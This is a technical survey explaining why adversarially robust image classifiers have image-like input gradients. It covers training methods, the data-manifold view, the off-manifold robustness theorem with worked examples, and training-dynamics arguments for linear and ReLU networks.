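# Why robust image classifiers have image-like gradients: off-manifold robustness, score functions and rival explanations

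## Image-like gradients in robust classifiers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a number for each class on a fixed list, such as "tailed frog" or "container ship". If the classifier is a neural network, we can also compute, with little extra computation, how fast any of these numbers would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. The rates for one output, collected over all pixels, make up the input gradient. It has the same height, width and colour channels as the picture, so it can be displayed as one. The input gradient of a network trained in the ordinary way looks like static, but if the network was trained to resist small changes to its input, the gradient often shows edges, outlines and parts of the object. Researchers call gradients with these visible features perceptually aligned.

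Image-like gradients need explaining because robust training wasn't designed to produce them. People built robust classifiers to deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change a network's answer. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that virtually any image has some perturbation, often too faint for a person to notice, that changes the answer, while random noise has to be very strong to do the same. Robust training was meant to protect networks against changes in those few directions, but it also made their gradients readable.

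### Logit, log-probability and loss gradients

"The gradient" of a classifier can mean several things. The last layer produces a raw number for each class, the logit $f_y(x)$ for class $y$ and input $x$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{f_c(x)}}.$$

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the correct class $y$. Differentiating the logit, the log-probability or the loss with respect to the pixels gives three different input gradients.

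For example, a classifier for two-pixel pictures, with pixel brightnesses $a$ and $b$, might have logits $f_{cat}=3a+2b$ and $f_{dog}=3a-2b$. The logit gradient for "cat" is $(3,2)$ at every input. The log-probability gradient for "cat" is $(1-p(cat\mid x))\cdot(0,4)$. At $b=0.55$, where the classifier gives "cat" a probability of about 0.9, this gradient is $(0,\,0.4)$. The loss gradient there is $(0,\,-0.4)$ if the correct label is "cat" and $(0,\,3.6)$ if it is "dog".

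The pixel that dominates the logit gradient is missing from the log-probability and loss gradients because it raises both logits equally, and anything added equally to every logit cancels in the softmax. The log-probability gradient also shrinks as the classifier grows confident, while the logit gradient in this example does not. The loss gradient is the log-probability gradient of the correct class with its sign reversed. A theory that predicts image-like structure in one of these gradients does not necessarily predict it in another.

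### Three routes to robustness

The standard method is adversarial training, in the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It looks for network weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the loss and $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Usually $S$ limits either the change to each single pixel (an $\ell_\infty$ limit) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (an $\ell_2$ limit), and the size of the limit is written $\varepsilon$. For the inner maximisation, the training program steps along the loss gradient so as to raise the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves $S$, and repeats. This procedure goes by the name of projected gradient descent. The program then updates the weights to lower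 the loss at the altered image. Mądry and colleagues' best network for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, kept an accuracy of 46% against their strongest attack.

Gradient-norm regularization attacks the sensitivity directly. It adds to the loss a penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient:

$$\min_\theta\; L+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2,$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace the idea to a 1992 method of Drucker and Le Cun called double backpropagation. The price is that training has to compute second derivatives, which slightly more than doubled the time per batch in their experiments.

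Randomized smoothing works on the outputs. From a base network $f$ it builds a new classifier that averages $f$ over Gaussian noise:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

In practice one averages over a finite number of noise draws. The base network is usually trained on noisy images too, since otherwise it would classify them badly. Smoothing is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the two largest smoothed probabilities at $x$ are $p_1$ and $p_2$, no perturbation of Euclidean length below $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big)$ can change the prediction, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that radius is about 0.64.

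### The data manifold and the score

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and almost every choice of those numbers looks like static. Researchers usually assume that real images lie on or near the data manifold, a surface of much lower dimension within the space of all possible images. The directions at an image $x$ divide into tangent directions, which run along the manifold, and normal directions, which are at right angles to it. Turning the photographed object slightly moves the image roughly along a tangent direction, while adding static moves it almost entirely in normal directions.

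Any vector $v$ at $x$, such as an input gradient, is the sum of a tangent component $P_x v$ and a normal component $(I-P_x)v$, where the matrix $P_x$ projects onto the tangent space. Their squared lengths add up to that of $v$. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and the pixel space has $d$, a random direction has on average a fraction $k/d$ of its squared length in the tangent component. A gradient is therefore very unlikely to lie mostly along the manifold by chance. The true manifold of natural images is unknown, so experiments have to use an estimate.

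The theories also rely on the score. For a probability density $p(x)$ over images, the score is $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, and it points towards more probable images. For a Gaussian density with centre $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the score is $(\mu-x)/\sigma^2$, which points towards the centre and gets longer with distance from it. The class-conditional score, $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$, points towards images that are more probable within class $y$.

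The score, $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$, is different from the log-probability gradient, $\nabla_x\log p(y\mid x)$. The density $p(x\mid cat)$ measures how probable a picture is among pictures of cats, so the lawn and the sofa count as much as the animal. But a lawn equally common behind cats and dogs does not affect $p(cat\mid x)$. If images lie exactly on a thin surface, their density is zero or undefined everywhere else, so researchers add a little noise to the data before working with scores. They then estimate the scores with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. Papers on classifiers often also use "score" to mean the output for a class, which is a different quantity.

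### The discovery

Ross and Doshi-Velez had already noticed the effect in 2017, on small images of digits and letters. Networks trained with the gradient penalty had smoother input gradients that made more intuitive sense. Adversarially trained networks showed only a slight difference, but their training used a weak, one-step attack. In a pilot study, 11 people also looked at digits that an attack had altered until a network classified them as a different digit. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, people agreed with the network's new label for 16.4% of the images made with the regularized network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary one. On photographed house numbers, the gap was narrower, at 46.3% compared with 40.0%. This is weak evidence because the study had so few participants, and it concerns the altered images more than the gradients themselves.

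Later papers usually credit the discovery to Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They plotted loss gradients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The gradients of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features a person would pick out, while those of ordinary networks had no visible pattern. They then altered images to raise the loss, allowing much larger changes than in training (on CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ distance of 4.7 rather than 0.314). The altered images often looked like members of another class when the network was robust, but like noisy copies of the originals when it was ordinary.

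Tsipras and colleagues' explanation was that people also ignore the small perturbations used in training, so a network trained to ignore them picks up something of human perception. This is incomplete, because insensitivity to small changes of every kind implies that the gradient is small but doesn't determine its direction. They called their experiments exploratory and asked for a deeper investigation.

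In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used this observation to generate images. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the training images of a class, drew a blurry seed image from it, and changed the seed step by step to lower the loss for that class. For ImageNet, 60 steps with one adversarially trained network produced recognisable images of the class, although the network classified only 45% of test images correctly.

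The quality of the pictures depends on the measure. On the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, they beat BigGAN, then the leading image generator, by 259 to 233. They did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones statistically and should be low, scoring 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues plausibly attributed the high Inception Score to their pictures being, in effect, adversarial examples, which tend to carry over to other classifiers and so get confident labels. In another test, a network trained with an $\ell_\infty$ limit to tell horses from zebras seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky. Following its gradients did not turn zebras into plausible horses, because the gradients reflected what the network had learned, including features of the background.

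Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) named the phenomenon in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* and showed that it also occurs without adversarial training, in a classifier made robust by randomized smoothing. Their base network was a ResNet-50, a common design for image classifiers, trained on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 steps to raise the average logit of a chosen class, estimating the gradient at each step from 20 noisy copies of the image and staying within a Euclidean distance of 40 from the original. The smoothed network, like an adversarially trained one, added features of the chosen class to the photograph, whereas an ordinary network made it grainy.

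With noise of $\sigma=0.25$, the procedure tended to scatter bits of the target class across the picture, while at $\sigma=1$ it tended to produce one coherent object. The images were far from perfect (a synthesised "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes), and Kaur and colleagues judged them by eye. Raising the logit gave more convincing pictures than lowering the cross-entropy loss. Also training the base network adversarially did not improve the images much. These experiments make it hard to argue that image-like gradients come from adversarial examples in particular.

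Recent papers continue to find image-like gradients in robust classifiers and to use them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that reconstruct people's faces from a classifier, and finds that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of the face. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses an adversarially trained classifier to steer generated images towards a class, because its gradients should produce visually convincing changes.

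Robust classifiers can have "perceptually aligned" gradients without seeing as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four robust ImageNet classifiers to generate 1,008 images, each of which two of the classifiers confidently labeled differently, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated to make it disagree with another classifier, each classifier predicted individual choices at about chance (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority choice of the other participants predicted them with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy. The design guarantees an average near 50%, since each choice agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. But no classifier matched people's choices clearly better than the others, and 17 other robust networks that weren't used to generate the images agreed with participants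 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

### Three phenomena under one name

Kaur and colleagues used "perceptually aligned gradients" to describe what happens when one follows the gradient over many steps, while others use the phrase to describe how a single gradient looks. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, found that the phrase covers three distinct phenomena.

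At a given image, the gradient of a robust classifier highlights features relevant to the class rather than distracting ones, as plots by Tsipras and colleagues show. The gradient can also be used to generate images: Santurkar and colleagues and Kaur and colleagues showed that repeated steps along it turn a seed or a photograph into something that looks like the chosen class.

The remaining phenomenon is older and involves no robust training. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) made up to about 50 copies of an image with Gaussian noise added, computed the gradient of an ordinary network's class output for each copy, and averaged the gradients. The averaged map was visibly cleaner than the gradient for the original image, and noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked best. They suspected that the derivatives of ordinary networks fluctuate sharply over tiny distances,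 and found such fluctuations along a path between two images that people cannot tell apart. Because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the average output, a SmoothGrad map estimates the gradient of a smoothed classifier, so Srinivas and colleagues group it with the other phenomena. Smilkov and colleagues also found that adding noise during training sharpens the maps, and that combining this with averaging works best. Kaur and colleagues' main experiments use both, so they do not show how much each contributes.

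A theory may explain one of these phenomena but not another. A theorem about gradients at real images applies to highlighting but may not explain generation, which soon moves away from real images and depends on the gradients it encounters there. Generation also needs gradients with the right signs, because each pixel must get brighter or darker as the class requires. Highlighting can work without the signs, and on ImageNet, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps by plotting absolute values. An account of how robust training changes a network's weights cannot by itself explain why SmoothGrad works, because SmoothGrad leaves the weights unchanged.

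### The explanations

Srinivas and colleagues attribute image-like gradients to off-manifold robustness, meaning that robust classifiers respond much less to changes normal to the data manifold than to changes along it, so the gradient lies mostly along the manifold. In energy-based accounts, the logits are unnormalised log densities over images, so a logit gradient approximates the score, and adversarial training improves the density. Other work connects classifiers smoothed with Gaussian noise to denoisers, which estimate a clean image from a noisy one and thereby give the score. Srinivas and colleagues also compare robust classifiers with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which outputs the true class probabilities and whose gradient should show only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. In the large-margin explanation, robust training moves the boundary between classes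 away from the data, and the gradient comes to resemble the input as this distance grows. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, argue that adversarial training selects, among the most accurate classifiers, one that balances low complexity against small gradients, where the kind of perturbation allowed in training determines how gradient size is measured.

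## Insensitivity off the data manifold and gradients that run along it

Before Srinivas and colleagues proposed off-manifold robustness as the reason for image-like gradients, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) conjectured in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* that adversarial training confines the loss gradient to the image manifold. They reasoned that because adversarial perturbations follow the loss gradient, the gradient should make more sense to people if the perturbed image still lies near the manifold.

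They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 against attacks of several strengths. They estimated an adversarial example's distance from the manifold by using a generative model to compress it into a short code and rebuild it, then measuring the distance between the example and its reconstruction. They analysed only attacks with an $\ell_2$ limit, because an $\ell_\infty$ limit changes the direction of the gradient. On all three datasets, adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks lay closer to the estimated manifold than those for ordinary networks, and training against stronger attacks brought them closer still.

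This is indirect evidence about the gradient, because the distance depends on where a multi-step attack ends up and on what the generative model can reconstruct. With such a model, a smooth perturbation could score as closer than a grainy one even if neither is a realistic change to the image.

### Tilted boundaries

To explain the cause, Kim and colleagues used Tanay and Griffin's 2016 account of adversarial examples. Suppose one class sits at $(1,0)$ and the other at $(-1,0)$, so the second pixel never varies. The classifier $f=x_1$, which predicts the class from the sign of $f$, gets both points right, and an attacker has to move a point by a distance of 1 to fool it. The classifier $f=x_1+10x_2$ also gets both right, but its tilted boundary passes within $1/\sqrt{101}\approx 0.1$ of each point. The shortest path to that boundary runs almost entirely along $x_2$. Adversarial training with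 perturbations limited to 0.5 would penalise the tilted classifier but not the upright one.

Kim and colleagues conjectured that adversarial training removes this kind of tilt along directions in which the data vary little. The loss gradient, which is generally perpendicular to the boundary, would then point along the data. To check this, they trained three small networks to separate two Gaussian clouds in the plane. The ordinary network's boundary was tilted, and training with stronger attacks removed more of the tilt. They left the theory and deeper experiments to future work.

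### Two definitions and a theorem

Srinivas and colleagues gave the idea a precise form. Take one output $f$ of a classifier, an image $x$ on the manifold, the projection $P_x$ onto the tangent space at $x$, and a random noise vector $u$ with normal part $u_{\text{off}}=(I-P_x)u$. The output is $\rho_1$-off-manifold robust if

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]}\le\rho_1 .$$

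The numerator is the mean squared change that the normal part of the noise causes, and the denominator is the change that all of it causes. The output has $\rho_2$-on-manifold aligned gradients if

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x)-P_x\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}\le\rho_2 ,$$

where the left side is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the normal component. If it is zero, the gradient runs exactly along the manifold. For Gaussian noise whose standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the two ratios are equal.

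To prove this, let $g$ be the gradient at $x$ and let $N=I-P_x$. Then $g=P_xg+Ng$, so the second ratio equals $\|Ng\|^2/\|g\|^2$.

Next, express these squared lengths as averages over noise. Since $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]=\sigma^2I$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top u)^2\big]=g^\top\,\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\,g=\sigma^2\|g\|^2 .$$

The matrix $N$ is symmetric, so $g^\top u_{\text{off}}=g^\top Nu=(Ng)^\top u$, and the same calculation gives $\mathbb{E}[(g^\top u_{\text{off}})^2]=\sigma^2\|Ng\|^2$. The factors of $\sigma^2$ cancel:

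$$\frac{\|Ng\|^2}{\|g\|^2}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top u_{\text{off}})^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top u)^2\big]} .$$

Finally, a first-order Taylor expansion gives $f(x+u)-f(x)=g^\top u$ plus a remainder that shrinks faster than $u$. As $\sigma\to0$, the remainder becomes negligible and the right-hand side becomes the ratio in the definition of off-manifold robustness. The argument holds only if $f$ is differentiable at $x$ with a nonzero gradient, since otherwise the ratio is undefined.

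For example, suppose the data lie on the $x_1$ axis and $f=3x_1+4x_2$. The gradient $(3,4)$ has tangent component $(3,0)$ and normal component $(0,4)$, so the normal share is $16/25=0.64$. Noise in $x_2$ alone changes $f$ by $4u_2$, which has a mean square of $16\sigma^2$, while noise in both pixels produces a change with a mean square of $25\sigma^2$. The ratio is again $16/25$, and it holds for noise of any size because $f$ is linear.

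The proof works for any noise that is equally strong in every direction and uncorrelated between directions, not just Gaussian noise. Worst-case perturbations give the same share. In the example, a step of length $\varepsilon$ normal to the manifold can raise $f$ by at most $4\varepsilon$ and an unrestricted step of that length by at most $5\varepsilon$, so the squared ratio is $(4/5)^2 = 16/25$.

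### What the theorem leaves to explain

The theorem is close to a restatement. A function's gradient describes its response to very small changes, so "responds little to small changes normal to the manifold" and "has a small normal derivative" mean the same thing. It is therefore circular to say that a classifier's gradient runs along the manifold because the classifier is off-manifold robust, unless the robustness has a separate explanation. The theorem does turn a question about how a gradient looks into one about how a classifier behaves, which an experimenter can test by perturbing images. A full explanation would also have to show why trained classifiers behave this way, and Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous account of that.

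Correct answers on the data do not determine the normal share of the gradient. In the example, $x_2$ is zero for every data point, so $f=3x_1+cx_2$ has the same outputs on the data for every $c$. The normal share is $c^2/(9+c^2)$, which is 0 for $c=0$ and 0.99 for $c=30$. In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved the general result that one can extend a smooth function on a curved manifold to the whole pixel space with essentially any normal derivatives.

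Training does not always pick a harmless extension on its own. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) constructs a counterexample using an infinitely wide two-layer network. Among all such networks with weights of a fixed size, this classifier has the largest worst-case output in favour of the correct class, and it makes no errors on test data. Yet its gradient is exactly normal to the manifold at more than 49% of the data points and exactly tangent to it at more than 49%.

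General robustness isn't enough either: dividing $f=3x_1+4x_2$ by 100 shrinks the gradient but leaves the normal share at 0.64.

The most robust classifier can have a gradient that is entirely normal to the data manifold. Suppose two classes lie on the parallel lines $x_2=1$ and $x_2=-1$. The classifier $f=x_2$ puts the boundary as far as possible from both, so no classifier withstands larger perturbations, yet its gradient $(0,1)$ is perpendicular to the data everywhere. Kim and colleagues' distance would lead to a different conclusion here, because a step of length 2 against the gradient takes a point from the upper line onto the lower one. The off-manifold explanation therefore requires that classes differ at least partly in directions along the manifold. If cats and dogs occupy separate surfaces, a classifier may have to use normal directions to tell them apart.

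### How small the normal share has to be

Any gradient satisfies the second definition with $\rho_2=1$, so the property is informative only when its value is stated. For small noise, the response to the normal part is at most $\rho_1/(1-\rho_1)$ times the response to the tangent part. In the example with a share of 0.64, that factor is $16/9$, so the output is more sensitive off the manifold than on it. The factor is below 1 only when the share is below one half.

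That standard is hard to meet because nearly all directions in pixel space are normal to the manifold. Bordt and colleagues generated images of handwritten digits from a model with ten adjustable numbers, so the images lay on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 pixels. The tangent component's length, as a fraction of the whole logit gradient's length, averaged 0.31 for an ordinary network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one, against about 0.1 for a random vector. These fractions can be compared with $\rho_2$ by squaring them and subtracting the result from 1. A tangent fraction of 0.31 corresponds to a normal share of 0.90, and 0.68 corresponds to 0.54, so by this measure more than half of a typical robust gradient is still off the manifold.

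The average squared gradient per direction is much larger for tangent directions than for normal ones. With a tangent fraction of 0.68, ten tangent directions hold 46% of the squared gradient and 1,014 normal directions share the rest, so the mean squared response to a small random tangent step is about 87 times that to a random normal step of the same length. For a fraction of 0.31, the factor is about 11.

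This affects how to read the experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, who compare tangent and normal perturbations of equal length. On CIFAR-10 they estimate 128 tangent directions among 3,072 pixel dimensions. If a classifier's gradient were spread evenly over all directions, its normal share would be 0.96, but the classifier would respond equally to small random steps of both kinds. A classifier can therefore respond less to normal perturbations in this test even when most of its squared gradient lies in normal directions.

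The choice between probabilities and logits also matters. Srinivas and colleagues define the classifier's outputs as probabilities but examine the gradients of logits. Let the data again lie on the $x_1$ axis, and let the logits be $f_{cat}=3x_1+10x_2$ and $f_{dog}=-3x_1+10x_2$. The term $10x_2$ cancels in the softmax, so the probabilities do not change under normal perturbations. The logit gradient for "cat", however, is $(3,10)$, with a normal share of 0.92. The theorem applies to each output separately, so robust probabilities do not guarantee aligned logit gradients.

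Even a gradient perfectly aligned with the data manifold would not be guaranteed to give a meaningful picture. Bordt and colleagues asked people to compare the tangent and normal components of several kinds of gradient-based map for digits. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the tangent component as more structured 580 times and never chose the normal component. This strongly supports a link between tangency and visible structure. But a random vector from the tangent space also looks structured, even though it is unrelated to the classifier or the class. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat tangency as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Srinivas and colleagues narrow the claim to a "signal manifold", which leaves out the parts of the image that carry no information about the label.

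### Noise of finite size

The theorem holds in the limit as the noise goes to zero, but experiments use noise far from that limit. Kaur and colleagues smoothed with Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.25$, which has a typical length of about 97 on a 224 by 224 colour image, even though it changes each pixel only a little.

At such distances, a classifier can have either property without the other. Suppose the data again lie on the $x_1$ axis and $f=3x_1+0.004\sin(1000x_2)$. At the origin the gradient is $(3,4)$, so its normal share is again 0.64. But the sine term never exceeds 0.004, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the normal noise contributes less than one ten-thousandth of the mean squared change. This classifier is off-manifold robust in any practical sense, even though its gradient is mostly normal. Averaging the gradient over the same noise cancels the rapid oscillation and leaves almost exactly $(3,0)$.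 SmoothGrad could clean up gradients in this way if the fluctuations Smilkov and colleagues saw in ordinary networks are mainly in normal directions.

The function $f=3x_1+4x_2^2$ fails in the opposite way. Its gradient at the origin is $(3,0)$, exactly along the data, but $f$ is still sensitive to large noise normal to the data. The normal noise accounts for 5% of the mean squared change in $f$ when $\sigma=0.1$ and 84% when $\sigma=1$.

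If the manifold is curved, only small tangent steps stay close to it. Suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, so that the tangent at the point $(1,0)$ is vertical. A tangent step of length 0.1 ends only 0.005 from the circle, but one of length 1 ends 0.41 away, so large "on-manifold" noise is partly off the manifold. A normal step of length 2 towards the centre lands on $(-1,0)$, another data point that may belong to another class, in which case a good classifier ought to respond to the step. Srinivas and colleagues point out that the flatter the manifold, the larger the normal noise can be before it reaches the manifold again. They expect image manifolds to be quite smooth, citing work on the surfaces that generative models produce, but those surfaces may be smoother than the one on which real photographs lie.

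### Functions of the nearest manifold point

For one class of functions, the result is exact at a finite distance from the manifold. *The Manifold-Index Model* (Wu and Maggioni, 2026) studies the statistical problem of learning a function of many variables that depends on its input only through the nearest point on an unknown manifold. Such a function has the form $F(x)=f(\Pi(x))$, where $\Pi(x)$ is the point on the manifold nearest to $x$ and $f$ is defined only on the manifold. A classifier of this kind would replace each image with the closest image on the manifold and classify that.

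The nearest point on the manifold has to be unique. The manifold's reach is the largest distance within which this holds everywhere. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally close to every point on it. A flat plane has infinite reach.

Let $q$ be a point on the manifold and $z$ a normal offset shorter than the reach. All the points $q+z$ have the same nearest point $q$, so $F$ has the same value at each of them, and its derivative in every normal direction is zero. The gradient at $q+z$ must then lie in the tangent space at $q$, however far out the point is within the reach. Wu and Maggioni also work out its size and direction there. For a single output,

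$$\nabla F(q+z)=(I-S_z)^{-1}\,\nabla_{\mathcal M} f(q),$$

where $\nabla_{\mathcal M} f(q)$ is the gradient of $f$ along the manifold and $S_z$ is a symmetric matrix, acting on tangent vectors, that describes how the manifold bends in the direction of $z$. If $q$ moves a small distance $a$ along the manifold and carries the offset with it, then $q+z$ moves by $(I-S_z)a$ in the tangent directions. The gradient has to make up for the difference, hence the inverse.

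A cylinder of radius 1 illustrates the effect. At a distance $r$ outside the surface, the path around the cylinder through a given angle is $1+r$ times as long as on the surface, so the gradient's component around the cylinder is multiplied by $1/(1+r)$. The component along the axis does not change. For $r=0.5$ the factor is $2/3$, and at the same distance inside the surface it is 2. The gradient can therefore turn within the tangent plane as the offset changes, but it never has a component perpendicular to the surface.

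Both ratios in the definitions are zero wherever the gradient is nonzero, for any noise that keeps the input within the manifold's reach. Conversely, if the gradient at every point near the manifold lies in the tangent space at the nearest manifold point, the function cannot change along the normals, so it depends only on the nearest point. Constancy along the normals is therefore the finite-distance counterpart of the local property in the theorem.

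The model has strict conditions: the manifold must have positive reach, and inputs must lie closer to the manifold than its reach. For the gradient formula, Wu and Maggioni also assume that the manifold is bounded, closed, without edges and three times continuously differentiable, and that offsets are at most a fixed fraction $c$ of the reach, with $c$ below $2/3$. The matrix $(I-S_z)^{-1}$ then scales tangent vectors by a factor between $1/(1+c)$ and $1/(1-c)$. Nobody knows the reach of the manifold of natural images, and that manifold probably has edges, since a shadow cannot get darker than black.

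Wu and Maggioni also tested a case in which the model holds only approximately. They simulated a particle moving randomly in 20 dimensions while forces quickly pull it towards a sphere, and asked which of four targets it reaches first. The answer depends on the whole starting position, but mostly on the nearest point of the sphere. From 400,000 starting positions, typically about twice the reach away, their method recovered the sphere's tangent planes with an error of 0.054, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the estimated plane contains a direction at right angles to the true one. The function is nearly constant along the normals because the forces quickly remove normal displacements, and an image classifier has no such mechanism unless training supplies one.

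## How training can remove the normal component of the gradient

None of the three methods for making a classifier robust uses information about where the data manifold lies. Gradient-norm regularization penalises sensitivity equally in every direction, an attack with an $\ell_2$ limit may move the image in any direction, and Gaussian noise is equally strong in all directions. So it is surprising that they would shrink the gradient's normal component more than its tangent component. Srinivas and colleagues give two arguments for why they might, one about the training objective and one about linear models.

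### The trade-off argument

The tangent and normal components of a gradient are at right angles, so a penalty on its squared length splits into two penalties:

$$L+\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2=\Big(L+\lambda\|P_x\nabla f\|^2\Big)+\lambda\|(I-P_x)\nabla f\|^2 .$$

The loss $L$ depends only on the values of $f$ at the training images, which lie on the manifold. If the classifier has to tell apart images along the manifold, $f$ must change along it, so lowering the loss requires a tangent gradient, which the penalty pushes toward zero. The loss does not depend on the normal part of the gradient. Training could therefore reduce the normal part to zero without raising the loss, however small $\lambda$ is, while the tangent part reaches a value that balances the loss against the penalty. Srinivas and colleagues therefore predict that once the penalty is strong enough to reduce the tangent part substantially,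 the training loss should rise and performance on new images should fall.

The argument assumes that training can change the normal part without disturbing the tangent part. Anders and colleagues prove that this is possible for smooth functions in general, but it may not be possible for a particular network, because the same weights determine both parts. The argument also compares values of the objective, but gradient descent may not reach the lowest one.

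The effect of a gradient penalty also depends on which gradient it penalises. Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the loss gradient. In the earlier example with logits $3x_1+10x_2$ and $-3x_1+10x_2$, the shared term cancels in the softmax, so the loss gradient has no normal component to penalise, and the logit gradients stay mostly normal to the manifold. Adversarial training on the cross-entropy loss would not change this term either, so removing it would require something else, such as a penalty on the weights.

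### A linear classifier

The second argument concerns linear models, where we can follow the training exactly. Let the model's only output be $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let all the data lie on the $x_1$ axis. The input gradient of $f$ is $(w_1,w_2)$, so penalizing its squared length is the same as weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights.

The derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is the average of $L'(f)\,x_2$ over the data. It is zero because $x_2$ is always zero. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps, only the penalty $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ moves $w_2$:

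$$\frac{dw_2}{dt}=-2\lambda w_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w_2(t)=w_2(0)\,e^{-2\lambda t}.$$

Without a penalty, $w_2$ keeps its starting value. With $\lambda=0.1$, a starting value of 4 falls to about 0.54 at $t=10$. Suppose the loss is $(w_1-3)^2$ and $w_1$ starts at 3. Then $w_1$ settles at $3/(1+\lambda)\approx2.73$, and the normal share of the gradient's squared length falls from 0.64 to 0.04 by $t=10$. The penalty shrinks the tangent weight by 9% and eventually removes the normal weight.

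The same thing happens with any number of pixels. At the minimum of the loss plus the penalty, the weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, $w=\sum_i\alpha_i x_i$. If it had a component at right angles to all of them, removing that component would shorten $w$ without changing any output on the training data. So if the images lie in a linear subspace, the gradient does too, and normal perturbations of any size leave the classifier's output unchanged. Gradient descent without a penalty also produces a weighted sum of training images if the weights start at zero, since every update is such a sum. If the weights start at random values, these updates leave their initial normal component unchanged, and the penalty is needed only to remove it.

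Srinivas and colleagues say that a linear model also gives zero weight to inputs that are uncorrelated with the label. This can be false when those inputs are correlated with other inputs. Let $x_1=s+n$ and $x_2=n$, where $s$ is the label and $n$ is independent noise. Then $x_2$ is uncorrelated with the label, but the best weights are $(1,-1)$, because subtracting $x_2$ from $x_1$ removes the noise.

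Real images do not lie exactly in a subspace. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (He, Tsai and Ward, 2022) adds label-independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in the normal directions. The data then determine the normal weights even without a penalty. With $N$ examples, the best normal weights are at most of order $1/(\sigma\sqrt N)$, so they are small only if $N$ is much larger than $1/\sigma^2$. Gradient descent also takes time of order $1/\sigma^2$ to reach them.

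Adding layers to a linear network lets training change the normal part of the gradient, because the layers multiply one another. He et al. analysed such networks with exactly flat data, no penalty, vanishingly small steps and layers that start out balanced in size. When the tangent part starts small and has to grow, the normal part generally grows too, making the network more sensitive off the manifold. The tangent part grows faster, though, so the normal part's share of the gradient falls. When the tangent part starts too large, both parts shrink and the normal share rises. A falling normal share during training therefore doesn't prove that the normal part is getting smaller.

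### ReLU networks with data in a flat subspace

The strongest non-linear results concern networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied the two-class network

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(0,\,w_i^\top x).$$

The data lie in a $(d-\ell)$-dimensional linear subspace of the $d$-dimensional input space, which leaves $\ell$ normal directions. The initial entries of each $w_i$ are Gaussian with variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$, and gradient descent, ordinary or stochastic, trains only the $w_i$.

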